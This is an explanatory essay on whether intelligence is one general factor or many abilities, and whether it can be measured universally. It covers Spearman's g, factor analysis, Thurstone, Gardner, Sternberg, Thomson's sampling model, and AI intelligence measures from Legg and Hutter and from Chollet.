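# Is intelligence one dimension or many, and can there be a universal measure of it?

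## What it means for intelligence to have one dimension or many

Intelligence usually means whatever allows a person, an animal or a machine to solve problems, learn from experience and reach goals in changing circumstances. Psychologists have measured it since the early twentieth century without agreeing on what it is. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), cites a 1986 survey in which two dozen prominent psychologists each defined it somewhat differently. Researchers disagree partly about whether intelligence is one thing or several. Some hold that a single quantity underlies all mental performance, and that people differ in how much of it they have. Others see only separate abilities, such as using words, working with numbers or finding one's way, which an overall score lumps together.

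A property has one dimension when a single number line captures it. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, an online textbook, gives height as an example, and describes a common model of intelligence with two dimensions, mathematical and verbal ability. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, the philosophers Hedden and Nebel (2024) call a concept multidimensional when several underlying factors determine whether, and to what degree, it applies to something. Democracy is one of their examples, since voter turnout, civil liberties and judicial independence all help determine how democratic a country is. People can still call one country more democratic than another, but they need some view of how much extra turnout makes up for a given loss of judicial independence.

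In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". He inferred this from the fact that pupils who did well in one subject or test tended to do well in others. A century later, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula, set out at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), that would score any agent by its success across all the environments a computer could in principle simulate.

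These proposals answer different questions, which people often confuse. The statistical question is whether members of a population who score well on one task also tend to score well on others. The causal question is whether a single capacity produces that pattern. The universal question is whether one number can rank all possible minds, including minds that nobody has met or built.

Chollet borrows an analogy from earlier writers that shows how the statistical, causal and universal questions can have different answers. If a large group of people took a set of physical tests, such as a sprint, a marathon, a swim, sit-ups and basketball throws, he expects that all the results would correlate and a statistician could extract a general factor of physical fitness. He offers this as an intuition and reports no data. Fitness would then have one dimension statistically, but probably not causally,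 because it seems to come from many interdependent things in the body. It is plainly not universal, since a very fit person would die on the surface of Venus.

A universal ranking of intelligence does not require intelligence to have a single cause. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning, memory and abstraction, and leave open which of these an agent has, so two machines could get the same score in entirely different ways.

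### Correlation, factors and components

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores vary together. It runs from −1, where the ranking on one test is the reverse of the ranking on the other, through 0, where there is no linear tendency, to 1, where the scores rise together in exact proportion. Values in between allow more exceptions than they might suggest. If scores on two tests follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.4, two people picked at random rank in the same order on both tests about 63% of the time, compared with 50% when r is 0. Spearman warned that a correlation is a tendency with exceptions, and the best musician in one of his schools was far from the top intellectually.

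Psychologists use the term positive manifold for the pattern in which every pair of tests in a set correlates positively. A factor is an unobserved quantity that statisticians introduce to account for such a pattern. The simplest model treats each score as a mixture of something all the tests share and something specific to that test, including luck on the day. The shared part is the general factor, or g, and a test's loading is how strongly it depends on g. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman estimated loadings of 0.99 for classics and 0.70 for music. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor accounts for, so g accounted for about half of the variation in music.

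A principal component is a more mechanical thing. It is a weighted sum of the test scores, with the weights chosen so that the sum captures as much of the variation as possible. Researchers often use the first principal component as a stand-in for g, and they report its share of the total variation as a sign of how dominant g is. For K tests that all correlate with one another at the same positive r, that share is

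(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If every test is scaled so that its variance, the usual measure of spread, is 1, the total variance is K. Because the tests are interchangeable, the weighted sum that captures the most variance gives them equal weight. When the squared weights add up to 1, the variance of this sum is 1 + (K − 1)r, because each test contributes its own spread and its overlap with the K − 1 others. With four tests and r = 0.4, the sum accounts for 2.2 of the total variance of 4, or 55%, and the three remaining components account for 15% each.

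The first component's share of the variance depends on the number of tests as well as on their correlations. Four unrelated tests would still give it 25%, because the four components would split the variance equally. At the same r of 0.4, two tests give 70% and ten give 46%. Real correlations are never all equal, but the formula is often close. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated language models as test-takers and analysed four AI benchmarks in successive periods. In one period the average correlation was 0.90, for which the formula gives 92.5%, and he reported 92%. In a later period, with only four models and an average correlation of 0.43, the formula gives 57%, but he reported 64%, because some pairs of benchmarks correlated far more strongly than others.

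These calculations can't show what causes the correlations. Factor analysis and principal components both start from the correlations, so two mechanisms that produce the same correlations will produce the same factor. Krakauer calls the statistical regularity "psychometric g" and a real capacity that would explain it "psychological g".

The g factor also describes a population rather than any single mind, as Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) stress in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. It summarises how the members of a group differ, so a different group taking the same tests can yield a different factor. The relevant group is fairly clear for humans, but for machines it is whatever collection of systems the researcher has put together.

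### Why one number needs weights

Suppose that three agents attempt three tasks, each marked out of ten.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, task 1 counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5.33 | 6.25 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5.67 | 5.25 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Agents A and B each do at least as well as agent C on every task and better on some, so they rank above C under any positive weights. The order of A and B depends on the weights. B leads if the tasks count equally, and A leads if task 1 counts twice as much as task 2. They tie when task 1 has 1.2 times the weight of task 2, and the scores give no basis for choosing a weighting above or below that ratio.

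If agents are ranked only by whether one is at least as good as another on every task, the result is a partial ordering. It can put A and B above C but leave A and B unranked against each other. A complete ordering ranks every pair, allowing ties. To make the partial ordering complete, someone has to supply a rule for combining the tasks, which D'Ambrosio and Hedden call an aggregation function in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) makes the same point about AI agents. When performance has several dimensions, they cannot be ranked in a single order unless someone imposes an aggregate such as uniform weighting.

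Equal weighting doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the marking scale. If the examiner had marked task 2 out of five, A would have scored 1 on it and B would have scored 4, and A would have had the higher plain average. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues raise this problem for test scores in general, since it is rarely clear why 0.75 on one task should represent the same achievement as 0.75 on another. The problem is worse when the dimensions allow different types of scale, which is the subject of Hedden and Nebel's article. For instance, if one dimension gives only an order of finish, it provides no distances to average.

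One response is to ignore the margin of each win, as chess ratings do. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares two agents only by the set of environments in which each outperforms the other, so a lead of 10,000 points counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. This removes the problem of scale, but A and B have one win each and a draw, so such a method still needs a way to decide which wins matter.

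When performance on different tasks is strongly correlated, an agent that beats another on one task will usually beat it on the rest, so most sensible weightings of the tasks give similar rankings. The choice of weights matters much more when the correlations are weak. Human scores on different cognitive tests tend to correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold, and this can make a single score for humans fairly robust to the choice of weights. It doesn't guarantee the same for a population of octopuses and chess programs.

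Legg and Hutter cannot avoid choosing how to weight environments. They want to sum over infinitely many of them, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Some environments must therefore count for more than others, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones.

### Agents, environments and rewards

To compare a child, a rat and a program, Legg and Hutter needed a way to describe tasks without assuming language or hands. They used the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, and after each one it returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's success is the reward it collects. Animal trainers work in much the same way because they can't explain a task to a rat. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a poor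 score may mean either that the agent could not do the task or that it never found out what the task was.

Their example is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, 0, 1 or 2, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the dollar or nothing is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, the same policy earns 18 cents, while an agent that notices the bias and switches to 2 earns 81 cents.

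Even within one environment, a measure must also decide how much weight to give rewards received at different times. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly settles for a reward of 0.9 per round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds, their totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and leads after that. Which agent is better depends on how much early reward counts relative to late reward.

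### Skill at a task and the ability to acquire skills

Definitions of intelligence differ over whether it means the skill an agent has now or its ability to learn. In predicting coin flips, for example, an agent that always guesses 1 has a skill that suits fair coins, while an agent that tracks the results and adjusts is able to learn. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns fast but can do little, is less intelligent than an adult. They call most standard intelligence tests static because the tests sample a person's current knowledge and one-off problem-solving, leaving the examiner to infer the capacity to learn.

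Chollet argues that this inference works for humans but not for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. A chess program may have no such abilities. Legg and Hutter make the same point with Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

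Chollet argues that developers can produce skill in two ways, by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one it has stored. With enough examples it could play any video game well, but it could hardly cope with anything unlike them. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differed from that experience. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this but accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of it.

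In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions of intelligence by whether they require a system to do tasks or to learn them, and they fault Legg and Hutter for emphasising ability over adaptability. That criticism seems hasty, because Legg and Hutter's agent does not know in advance which environment it is in. In most environments it can earn much reward only by learning, and it earns less if it learns slowly. Their score therefore combines ability and adaptability, whereas Chollet tries to measure adaptability separately.

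### General and universal

"General" can refer to the spread of an agent's abilities as distinct from their level. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example of two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first scores something on every task, while the second fails two of them completely. The researchers consider the second more general because it solves the easy problems consistently and falls off sharply as they get harder, whereas the first fails every problem in one domain. The first looks more general if only the task scores are compared, so breadth, like an overall average, depends on how one divides up the tasks.

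"General" can also refer to a range of tasks, and in this sense it differs from "universal". Chollet reserves "generality" for the ability to handle new tasks across the whole range of human experience. "Universality" would extend this to any task that could practically be tackled in our universe. Legg and Hutter's range is wider in principle, since it includes every computable environment, whether or not anything like it exists. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has accused the AI researcher Yann LeCun of confusing "general" with "universal".

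Chollet cites experiments on the travelling salesman problem, in which people look for the shortest route through a set of points on a page. They solve it almost perfectly when there are few points, but when asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Intelligence tests consist of tasks that humans recognise and can perform, so they are unlikely to include many problems of the second kind. The general factor found in such tests is therefore general across tasks that humans selected for humans.

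## Human test scores: the general factor and the abilities beneath it

### What Spearman measured

For his 1904 study, Spearman tested 123 people: children at a village school in Berkshire, boys at a preparatory school that mainly supplied Harrow, and 26 adults. He measured the smallest difference between two musical tones, two shades of grey or two weights that each person could judge correctly about eight times in ten. To assess intelligence, he used examination results, the same results adjusted for age, teachers' impressions, and "common sense", without deciding in advance what intelligence was. For common sense, he asked the two oldest village children, separately, to rank their schoolmates' sharpness outside school.

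He tested 24 of the village children one at a time. The three senses and three rankings of intelligence gave nine correlations, all of them positive, with an average of 0.38. Spearman thought that this was too low, because errors in either set of scores weaken the correlation between them. He corrected for this by dividing by the square root of the product of two further figures, the average correlation among the intelligence rankings (0.55) and the average correlation among the senses (0.25):

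0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1.

Spearman concluded that whatever the senses had in common was the same thing as whatever the intelligence rankings had in common. But his correction treated sight, hearing and touch as three imperfect measurements of one general power of discrimination, so it counted their weak agreement as error, though they might be separate abilities. Later studies confirmed that discrimination and intelligence correlate, but much more weakly than he claimed.

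The preparatory school gave him a better argument. These are the correlations he observed there, before any correction:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
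| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

The figures get smaller, almost without exception, to the right and down the table. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy, and a single factor would produce it. If two subjects correlate only because both depend on g, their correlation is the product of their loadings on g. The classics row should then exceed the French row by the same ratio in every other column. The ratios are 1.16 for English, 1.04 for mathematics, 1.02 for pitch and 1.11 for music, which is fairly steady for a school of fewer than forty boys.

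Spearman also found a case that one factor could not explain. Two Latin papers had less in common with two French papers than his theory required. After correction, the correlation between the Latin and French elements was 0.86, so about a quarter of what each pair shared was specific to that language. He thought such overlaps arose only between closely similar activities. Much of the later dispute was about how common such overlaps are.

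### From primary abilities to three levels

For *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938), the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave more than fifty tests to some 240 volunteers, most of them university students. He found about seven distinct factors, including verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. He reported no general factor.

He could do this because a set of correlations does not determine a unique set of factors. Suppose that two verbal tests correlate at 0.6, two spatial tests also correlate at 0.6, and each verbal test correlates at 0.3 with each spatial test. Three quite different models reproduce these figures exactly, apart from rounding:

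| Model | Loadings of each verbal test | Two verbal tests | Verbal with spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general factor plus separate verbal and spatial factors | 0.55 general, 0.55 verbal | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Uncorrelated verbal and spatial factors | 0.75 verbal, 0.20 spatial | 0.56 + 0.04 = 0.6 | 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3 |
| Verbal and spatial factors that correlate at 0.5 | 0.77 verbal | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |

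Thurstone wanted each test to depend on as few factors as possible. The model with uncorrelated factors doesn't achieve this, because every verbal test in it also depends slightly on the spatial factor. Fixing this means letting the factors correlate, and a statistician can then analyse those correlations in the same way as correlations between test scores. When Thurstone and his wife, the psychologist Thelma Thurstone, studied schoolchildren a few years later, they found correlated primary abilities and a general factor above them. The general factor had been harder to see in his first sample because academically selected students differ less from one another, which lowers the correlations between their test scores.

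Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, divided general ability into fluid and crystallised intelligence in the early 1940s. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has built up. Cattell supposed that people invest fluid ability in learning, which would explain why the two correlate. Fluid ability declines from early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge hold up much longer. Cattell's student John Horn added further broad abilities to the scheme and rejected g altogether.

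In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets from several decades of testing. He arranged the abilities he found in three levels, with dozens of narrow ones at the bottom, about eight broad ones (including fluid and crystallised intelligence) in the middle, and g at the top. Psychologists later merged his scheme with the work of Cattell and Horn into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which now guides the design of many test batteries. Bryan (2020) likens the model's broad abilities to Thurstone's primary ones and notes that researchers now identify more than 17.

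Lubinski (2004), in *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities*, described wide agreement that abilities form a hierarchy with the general factor, g, at the top. Researchers agree less about the middle of the hierarchy. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) compared three models on the same 436 adults and found that one based on verbal and perceptual abilities fitted better than either the fluid-crystallised model or Carroll's. The number of broad abilities researchers find also depends on which tests they include, since a battery without music tests cannot reveal a musical ability.

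### Does g change with the tests or the country?

A test that depends heavily on g in one battery usually does so in another, which suggests that g is not just a product of the tests chosen. The psychologist Robert Thorndike inserted 17 tests into six different batteries and compared their g loadings, which measure how strongly each test is related to g, across batteries. The loadings correlated at 0.52 to 0.94, with a median of 0.83.

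In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) compared the general factors from three batteries of mental tests, each by a different developer. The 436 participants, aged 18 to 79, were mostly twins who had grown up in separate homes, along with relatives and spouses. Each completed much of a week's testing, which included the batteries' 42 tests. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another non-verbal reasoning and patterns, and the third was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test with mostly free-response questions. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery separately, and the three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A model with a single g for all three batteries fitted the data about as well as one with a separate g for each.

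These correlations are between estimated factors, which exclude measurement error and whatever is specific to each test, so a person's actual scores on two batteries would agree less closely. The batteries also covered similar abilities. No task appeared in more than one of them, but all three tested vocabulary and had people manipulate shapes. The result shows that developers with different ideas about intelligence arrive at the same general factor when each tries to cover a wide range of abilities. A battery with a narrow or eccentric range might not produce the same factor.

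Johnson and colleagues suggest that g accounts for perhaps half of the variation in mental ability. The share is usually about 40 to 50% in a test battery, though it depends on the tests and on whether measurement error is counted. Squaring the 42 loadings in their study and averaging them gives a share of 38% for the raw scores. Individual tests ranged widely. A test that involved working out relationships in a family tree had the highest loading, 0.85, so g accounts for 72% of its variation, while one that involved tracing a path through dots had a loading of 0.31, or 10%. Particular skills such as numerical facility and memory span explain some of the rest, since they correlated from one battery to another.

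In this sample, the three vocabulary tests had g loadings of 0.81 or 0.82, while Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning about abstract patterns, had a loading of 0.67. This is surprising because many psychologists regard Raven's as the purest measure of g, although Johnson and colleagues used a modified, untimed version. *More than just 1 g* treats the wider pattern as a paradox. Fluid intelligence is usually the broad ability closest to g, yet the single tests with the highest loadings are often tests of crystallised knowledge. If g were simply a capacity for abstract reasoning, one would expect reasoning to rank first among both the broad abilities and the single tests.

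The test batteries came from Western countries, so psychologists also asked whether g might be a product of Western schooling. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, collected existing test data on 50,103 people in 97 samples from non-industrialised countries, where they thought it would be least likely to appear if it were such a product. According to RIOT IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), an account by Warne on a test vendor's site, the first analysis produced a single factor in 71 samples and several factors in the other 26. In 23 of those 26, a second analysis, of the correlations between the factors, produced g. The first factor accounted for about 46% of the variance on average, much as it does in Western samples.

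The 71 samples are better evidence than the 23, because when a first analysis yields only two factors and they correlate positively, a second analysis can hardly yield anything but one. A smaller study designed to test the point, *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, gave 11 tests to 217 adults in Ecuador and found that all 55 pairs of tests correlated positively and that the scores yielded a single general factor.

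Finding g in two countries does not make their average scores comparable, as Warne and Burningham acknowledge in a passage reproduced on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019). Comparing them requires measurement invariance, meaning that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both groups. A vocabulary test could correlate with every other test in each country and still contain words that are common in one country and rare in the other.

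### What the general factor predicts

General ability predicts school results best. In *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007), Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children from tests at age 11 to national examinations at 16. The general factor in the tests correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in the examination results. The test factor accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in mathematics results but less than 20% in art and design. School examinations resemble intelligence tests, and both reward reading and working quickly.

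Test scores predict job performance less well, and psychologists have sharply lowered their estimates of the correlation. For years they cited a figure of 0.51 from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. The correlations observed among employees are much lower, partly because supervisors' ratings are unreliable and partly because employers tend to hire people with higher scores, which narrows the range. Reviewers therefore adjust the observed figures upwards. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had overcorrected for the narrow range, often by applying a large adjustment to studies of existing employees whose employers had not used the test to hire them. They put the correlation at 0.31. A later review by Sackett and others, limited to studies from this century, found 0.16 before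 correction and 0.22 after.

At a correlation of 0.51, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen workers would be the better performer about 67% of the time. At 0.31 this falls to 60%, and at 0.22 to 57%. These odds are useful to a firm that hires thousands of people, but they are a weak guide to any one applicant. Not everyone has accepted the revision, because the right correction depends on facts about applicants that are often missing from old studies.

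Specific abilities improve predictions beyond what g alone provides. Coyle (2018), in *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, reviewed work on what remains of mathematical and verbal scores once g is removed, and on the difference between a person's mathematical and verbal scores. People who are stronger in mathematics than in verbal ability tend to go into science and engineering, and those with the opposite pattern tend to go into the humanities. Test profiles can therefore partly explain why two people with the same g have quite different careers.

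### Gardner and Sternberg

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed a more radical division in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He objected to starting from tests. His evidence included brain-damaged patients and savants with striking gaps between their abilities, studies of child development, and reports of what other cultures value. In *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory* (2006), Gardner and Moran define an intelligence as a "biopsychological potential to process information" that people can use to solve problems or make things their culture values. The current list has eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinaesthetic, naturalistic, interpersonal and intrapersonal (the capacity to understand oneself). Gardner has considered adding an existential intelligence but is not convinced it meets his criteria.

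Gardner presents the theory as a middle course between one all-purpose intelligence and countless small mental modules, and claims only that the eight intelligences are "relatively independent". Benbow (2013), who reviewed an application of the theory to education, thought the list was less new than Gardner suggested, because psychologists had already identified nearly all of these abilities with conventional tests. The main disagreement is over whether there is a general factor above them.

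For *Beyond g* (2006), Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 people two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences and a separate test of general ability. Every purely cognitive test correlated with general ability, and the whole set yielded a large general factor. One of the two tests with the highest loadings on that factor was a classification task chosen to represent naturalistic intelligence. The musical tests, the bodily-kinaesthetic tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not correlate significantly with general ability. The findings are evidence against the independence of the linguistic, spatial, logical and naturalistic intelligences, but they are compatible with Gardner's view that musical and bodily abilities are separate, if one is willing to call those abilities intelligences.

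Gardner replied that Visser and her colleagues had missed the core of his theory, and that their tests resembled those already used to argue for g. He had made the same complaint in a letter published in Chabris's *Does IQ Matter?* (1998), where he argued that psychometricians' conclusions result from the tools they use, chiefly short written tests with many linguistic, logical and spatial items. He thinks the tests correlate largely because they all require language and logic. He wants "intelligence-fair" assessments, which would judge bodily intelligence through movement and interpersonal intelligence through interaction with other people. In the 1980s he and his colleagues built some for preschool children and reported distinctive profiles at age three or four.

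The objection has some force against a written test of social skill, but less against Visser's study, which included non-verbal measures for most of the eight intelligences. Gardner and Moran accept that someone could build tests of each intelligence and examine the correlations, but they add that positive correlations might simply reflect how intelligences interact. If so, it's hard to see what pattern of scores would count against the theory. Gardner has chosen not to develop tests further, partly because he fears that schools would use them to label children. In *Addressing Critics of MI Theory*, he accuses those who insist on psychometric evidence of fighting the wars of the last century.

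Like Gardner, Robert Sternberg thinks conventional tests are too narrow, but he has been more willing to test his alternative. His triarchic theory distinguishes analytical intelligence, which IQ tests measure, from creative intelligence, which produces new ideas, and practical intelligence, which deals with everyday problems that have no single right answer. He argues that much of practical intelligence is unspoken knowledge of how things get done, and that g looks general only because testers have relied so heavily on analytical tasks.

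With support from the US College Board, Sternberg and his collaborators developed tests with tasks such as captioning an untitled cartoon (described in Macmillan's textbook chapter *Theories of Multiple Intelligences*). *The Rainbow Project* (2006) reported that adding these tests to admission-test scores and school grades improved predictions of first-year university grades. The factor structure was less favourable to the theory. Creative and practical performance tasks formed their own factors, but the multiple-choice items grouped together whether Sternberg had written them to be analytical, creative or practical. In 2003, Nathan Brody reanalysed earlier data from Sternberg's tests and also found that the three abilities correlated with one another and with g. Creative and practical tasks may well measure something that IQ tests miss, but Sternberg has not shown that they measure two further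 intelligences on a par with analytical ability.

### Weaker correlations at high ability

Even on conventional tests, g may matter more for some people than for others. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman compared 78 ordinary children with 22 children whom schools then classed as mentally defective. The average correlation between tests was 0.47 in the first group and 0.78 in the second. He called this a law of diminishing returns, by analogy with economics, because extra g seemed to add less and less to performance. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel revived the subject in 1989 with data from the Wechsler scales. Correlations in the lowest-scoring groups were up to twice as high as in the highest-scoring ones.

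If the pattern is real, people of low ability tend to do poorly on all kinds of tests, while highly able people have more uneven scores. One possible reason is that a weakness in a widely used process, such as attention, lowers performance on every task, while people without such a weakness are limited by more specific skills.

But this pattern is easy to produce by accident. If a test is too easy, able people bunch together near the top score, and scores that differ so little can't correlate strongly with anything. Comparing groups with different spreads of ability causes a similar problem. Aja Murray and colleagues, in *Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (2013), showed that lopsided score distributions could create the effect without any real change in g. Newer methods let the loadings vary continuously with ability instead of dividing people into groups. Elliot Tucker-Drob (2009) used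 such a method on more than 6,000 people aged 4 to 101 and still found that the general factor weakened as ability rose. A 2017 meta-analysis by Diana Blum and Heinz Holling also supported the effect on average. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain and a single battery can easily exaggerate it.

### Is g a thing?

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his successors of reification, treating an abstraction as if it were a physical object. He argued that factor analysis will extract a first component from any set of positively correlated variables, whatever the reason for the correlations. His example was a set of quantities that had all risen over the same years, including his own age, the population of Mexico and the price of Swiss cheese. These would yield a strong first component but have no meaningful common cause.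 He also pointed out that a statistician can make the general factor disappear by rotating the factors, as Thurstone did. The four verbal and spatial tests above illustrate this, since the model with two uncorrelated factors contains no g and fits as well as the others.

Defenders of g reply that Gould made too much of rotation. Thurstone himself ended up with correlated abilities and a general factor above them, and no rotation removes the positive correlations, which still need an explanation. The Swiss cheese example is also weaker than it looks. Those quantities correlate because each rises over time, whereas test scores come from different people at roughly the same time, so a shared trend can't explain why people who know many words also tend to be good at imagining how paper folds. Carroll and others added that a factor can be a hypothesis about why people differ, without itself being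 a thing. Like other scientific hypotheses, it can be tested against evidence outside the original data.

Neither the agreement between test batteries nor the predictions of school and job performance is evidence that g is a single cause, because both would also hold if g were only an average of many separate abilities. Godfrey Thomson had shown by 1916 that tests drawing on overlapping samples of small, independent abilities could produce the same correlations as a single cause.

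Spearman was more careful about this in 1904 than Gould's charge suggests. He wrote that a correlation alone does not show what kind of link lies behind it. Two people's fortunes may rise and fall together because they hold shares in the same company, while the weather may be linked to sunspots through a much more complicated interaction of forces. He added that "thingness" has "no place in strict natural science", and that working out the psychological nature of the common function would be a separate and very different task. But according to Science News' *Essence of g*, he later came to believe that g tapped into a "mental energy", for which his correlations gave no direct evidence.

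## Simulations: how separate abilities can produce one factor

Researchers who build a simulation know what causes the scores in it, but nobody knows what causes real test scores. Researchers can simulate people who have no general ability and give them simulated tests. If a general factor still appears in the scores, then finding one in real people can't by itself show that they have a general ability. Several models produce a general factor in this way, and they imply quite different things about the mind.

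### Thomson's dice

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to represent abilities. The score on each test was the total of a set of dice, and two tests could share some dice. The expected correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share, divided by the square root of the product of the number of dice in each. One of his tests used 20 dice and another used 21, with 5 in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

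Thomson set up ten tests and 145 dice. 109 of the dice counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards between two and five tests. Nothing in the model was general, because no die counted towards more than half of the tests. One throw of all the dice produced the ten scores of an imaginary boy, and Thomson and his students made 36 throws to simulate a class.

The class passed Spearman's check for a general factor. A single factor produces a hierarchy in which any two columns of the correlation table correlate perfectly, after a correction for sampling error. In Thomson's table, the four pairs of columns that met Spearman's standard for inclusion had an average correlation of 1.04 (the correction can push the figure above 1). Thomson also calculated the expected correlations for ten tests that did have a general factor, represented by 19 dice common to them all. The two sets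 of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that telling them apart would take more than a thousand subjects.

Spearman objected that the overlaps were prearranged. Thomson agreed that they were not random, but replied that Spearman's check had failed to detect the arrangement. He called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went.

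### Tests as random samples of the mind

Thomson later dropped the prearranged overlaps. *A Sampling Theory of Ability*, a chapter of the textbook he wrote with William Brown, shows that random overlaps also produce Spearman's hierarchy. In the model, the mind has N independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, and people vary equally in each. Each test draws on a random share p of them, and uses the same ones for everyone. A person's score is the sum of their levels on those elements.

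If every element has a variance of 1, a test that draws on a share p₁ has a variance of p₁N, and one that draws on p₂ has a variance of p₂N. An element belongs to both tests with probability p₁p₂, so the tests share about p₁p₂N elements, and this is their covariance. The expected correlation is therefore

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

With 1,000 elements and shares of 0.3 and 0.6, the tests use 300 and 600 elements and have about 180 in common. Their correlation is 180/√(300 × 600), or about 0.42.

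The correlation √(p₁p₂) equals √p₁ × √p₂, so it has the form that a single factor would produce, a product of two loadings. These two tests use 30% and 60% of the mind. A statistician who analysed many such tests would estimate loadings of 0.55 and 0.77 for these two and mistakenly conclude that g accounted for 30% of the variation in one and 60% in the other.

The match is close only if there are many elements. With 20 elements, two tests that used 6 and 12 of them would share 3.6 on average but could easily share 2 or 5, which would make their correlation 0.24 or 0.59. With 1,000 elements, chance moves the correlation by only about 0.02.

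The sampling model implies that tests correlate positively because it is hard to test one element at a time. If psychologists could isolate the elements, the correlations would disappear, whereas if a single cause affected every element, the elements would correlate even when tested separately. The model also implies that tests drawing on more of the mind should have higher g loadings. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings too. They added that scanning a picture and scanning one's memory seem unrelated but correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem similar but correlate only modestly. These findings count against simple random sampling, although a suitable arrangement of overlaps could reproduce them. That flexibility is a weakness, and Jensen considered the theory too vague to refute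 directly.

Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson merely restated Spearman's theory. If any element can help with any test, each element is a small piece of general ability, and the shares p₁ and p₂ are g loadings under another name. He adds that Thomson warned against treating g as a real thing but replaced one hypothetical entity with many. Tredoux is right about the mathematics, and he identifies an assumption that Thomson played down when he credited the hierarchy to the laws of chance. Random sampling would not produce a single factor if some elements could help only with verbal tests and others only with spatial ones. But the two theories still describe the mind differently. In Thomson's theory, if ten tests each drew on a random half of the elements, only about one element in a thousand would contribute to all ten, and a person could be strong in some elements and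 weak in others.

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the theory and argued that test data do not require Spearman's interpretation. A sequel, *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013), showed how to fit the model to scores and use it to estimate a person's ability. It concluded that the sampling and single-factor models are statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

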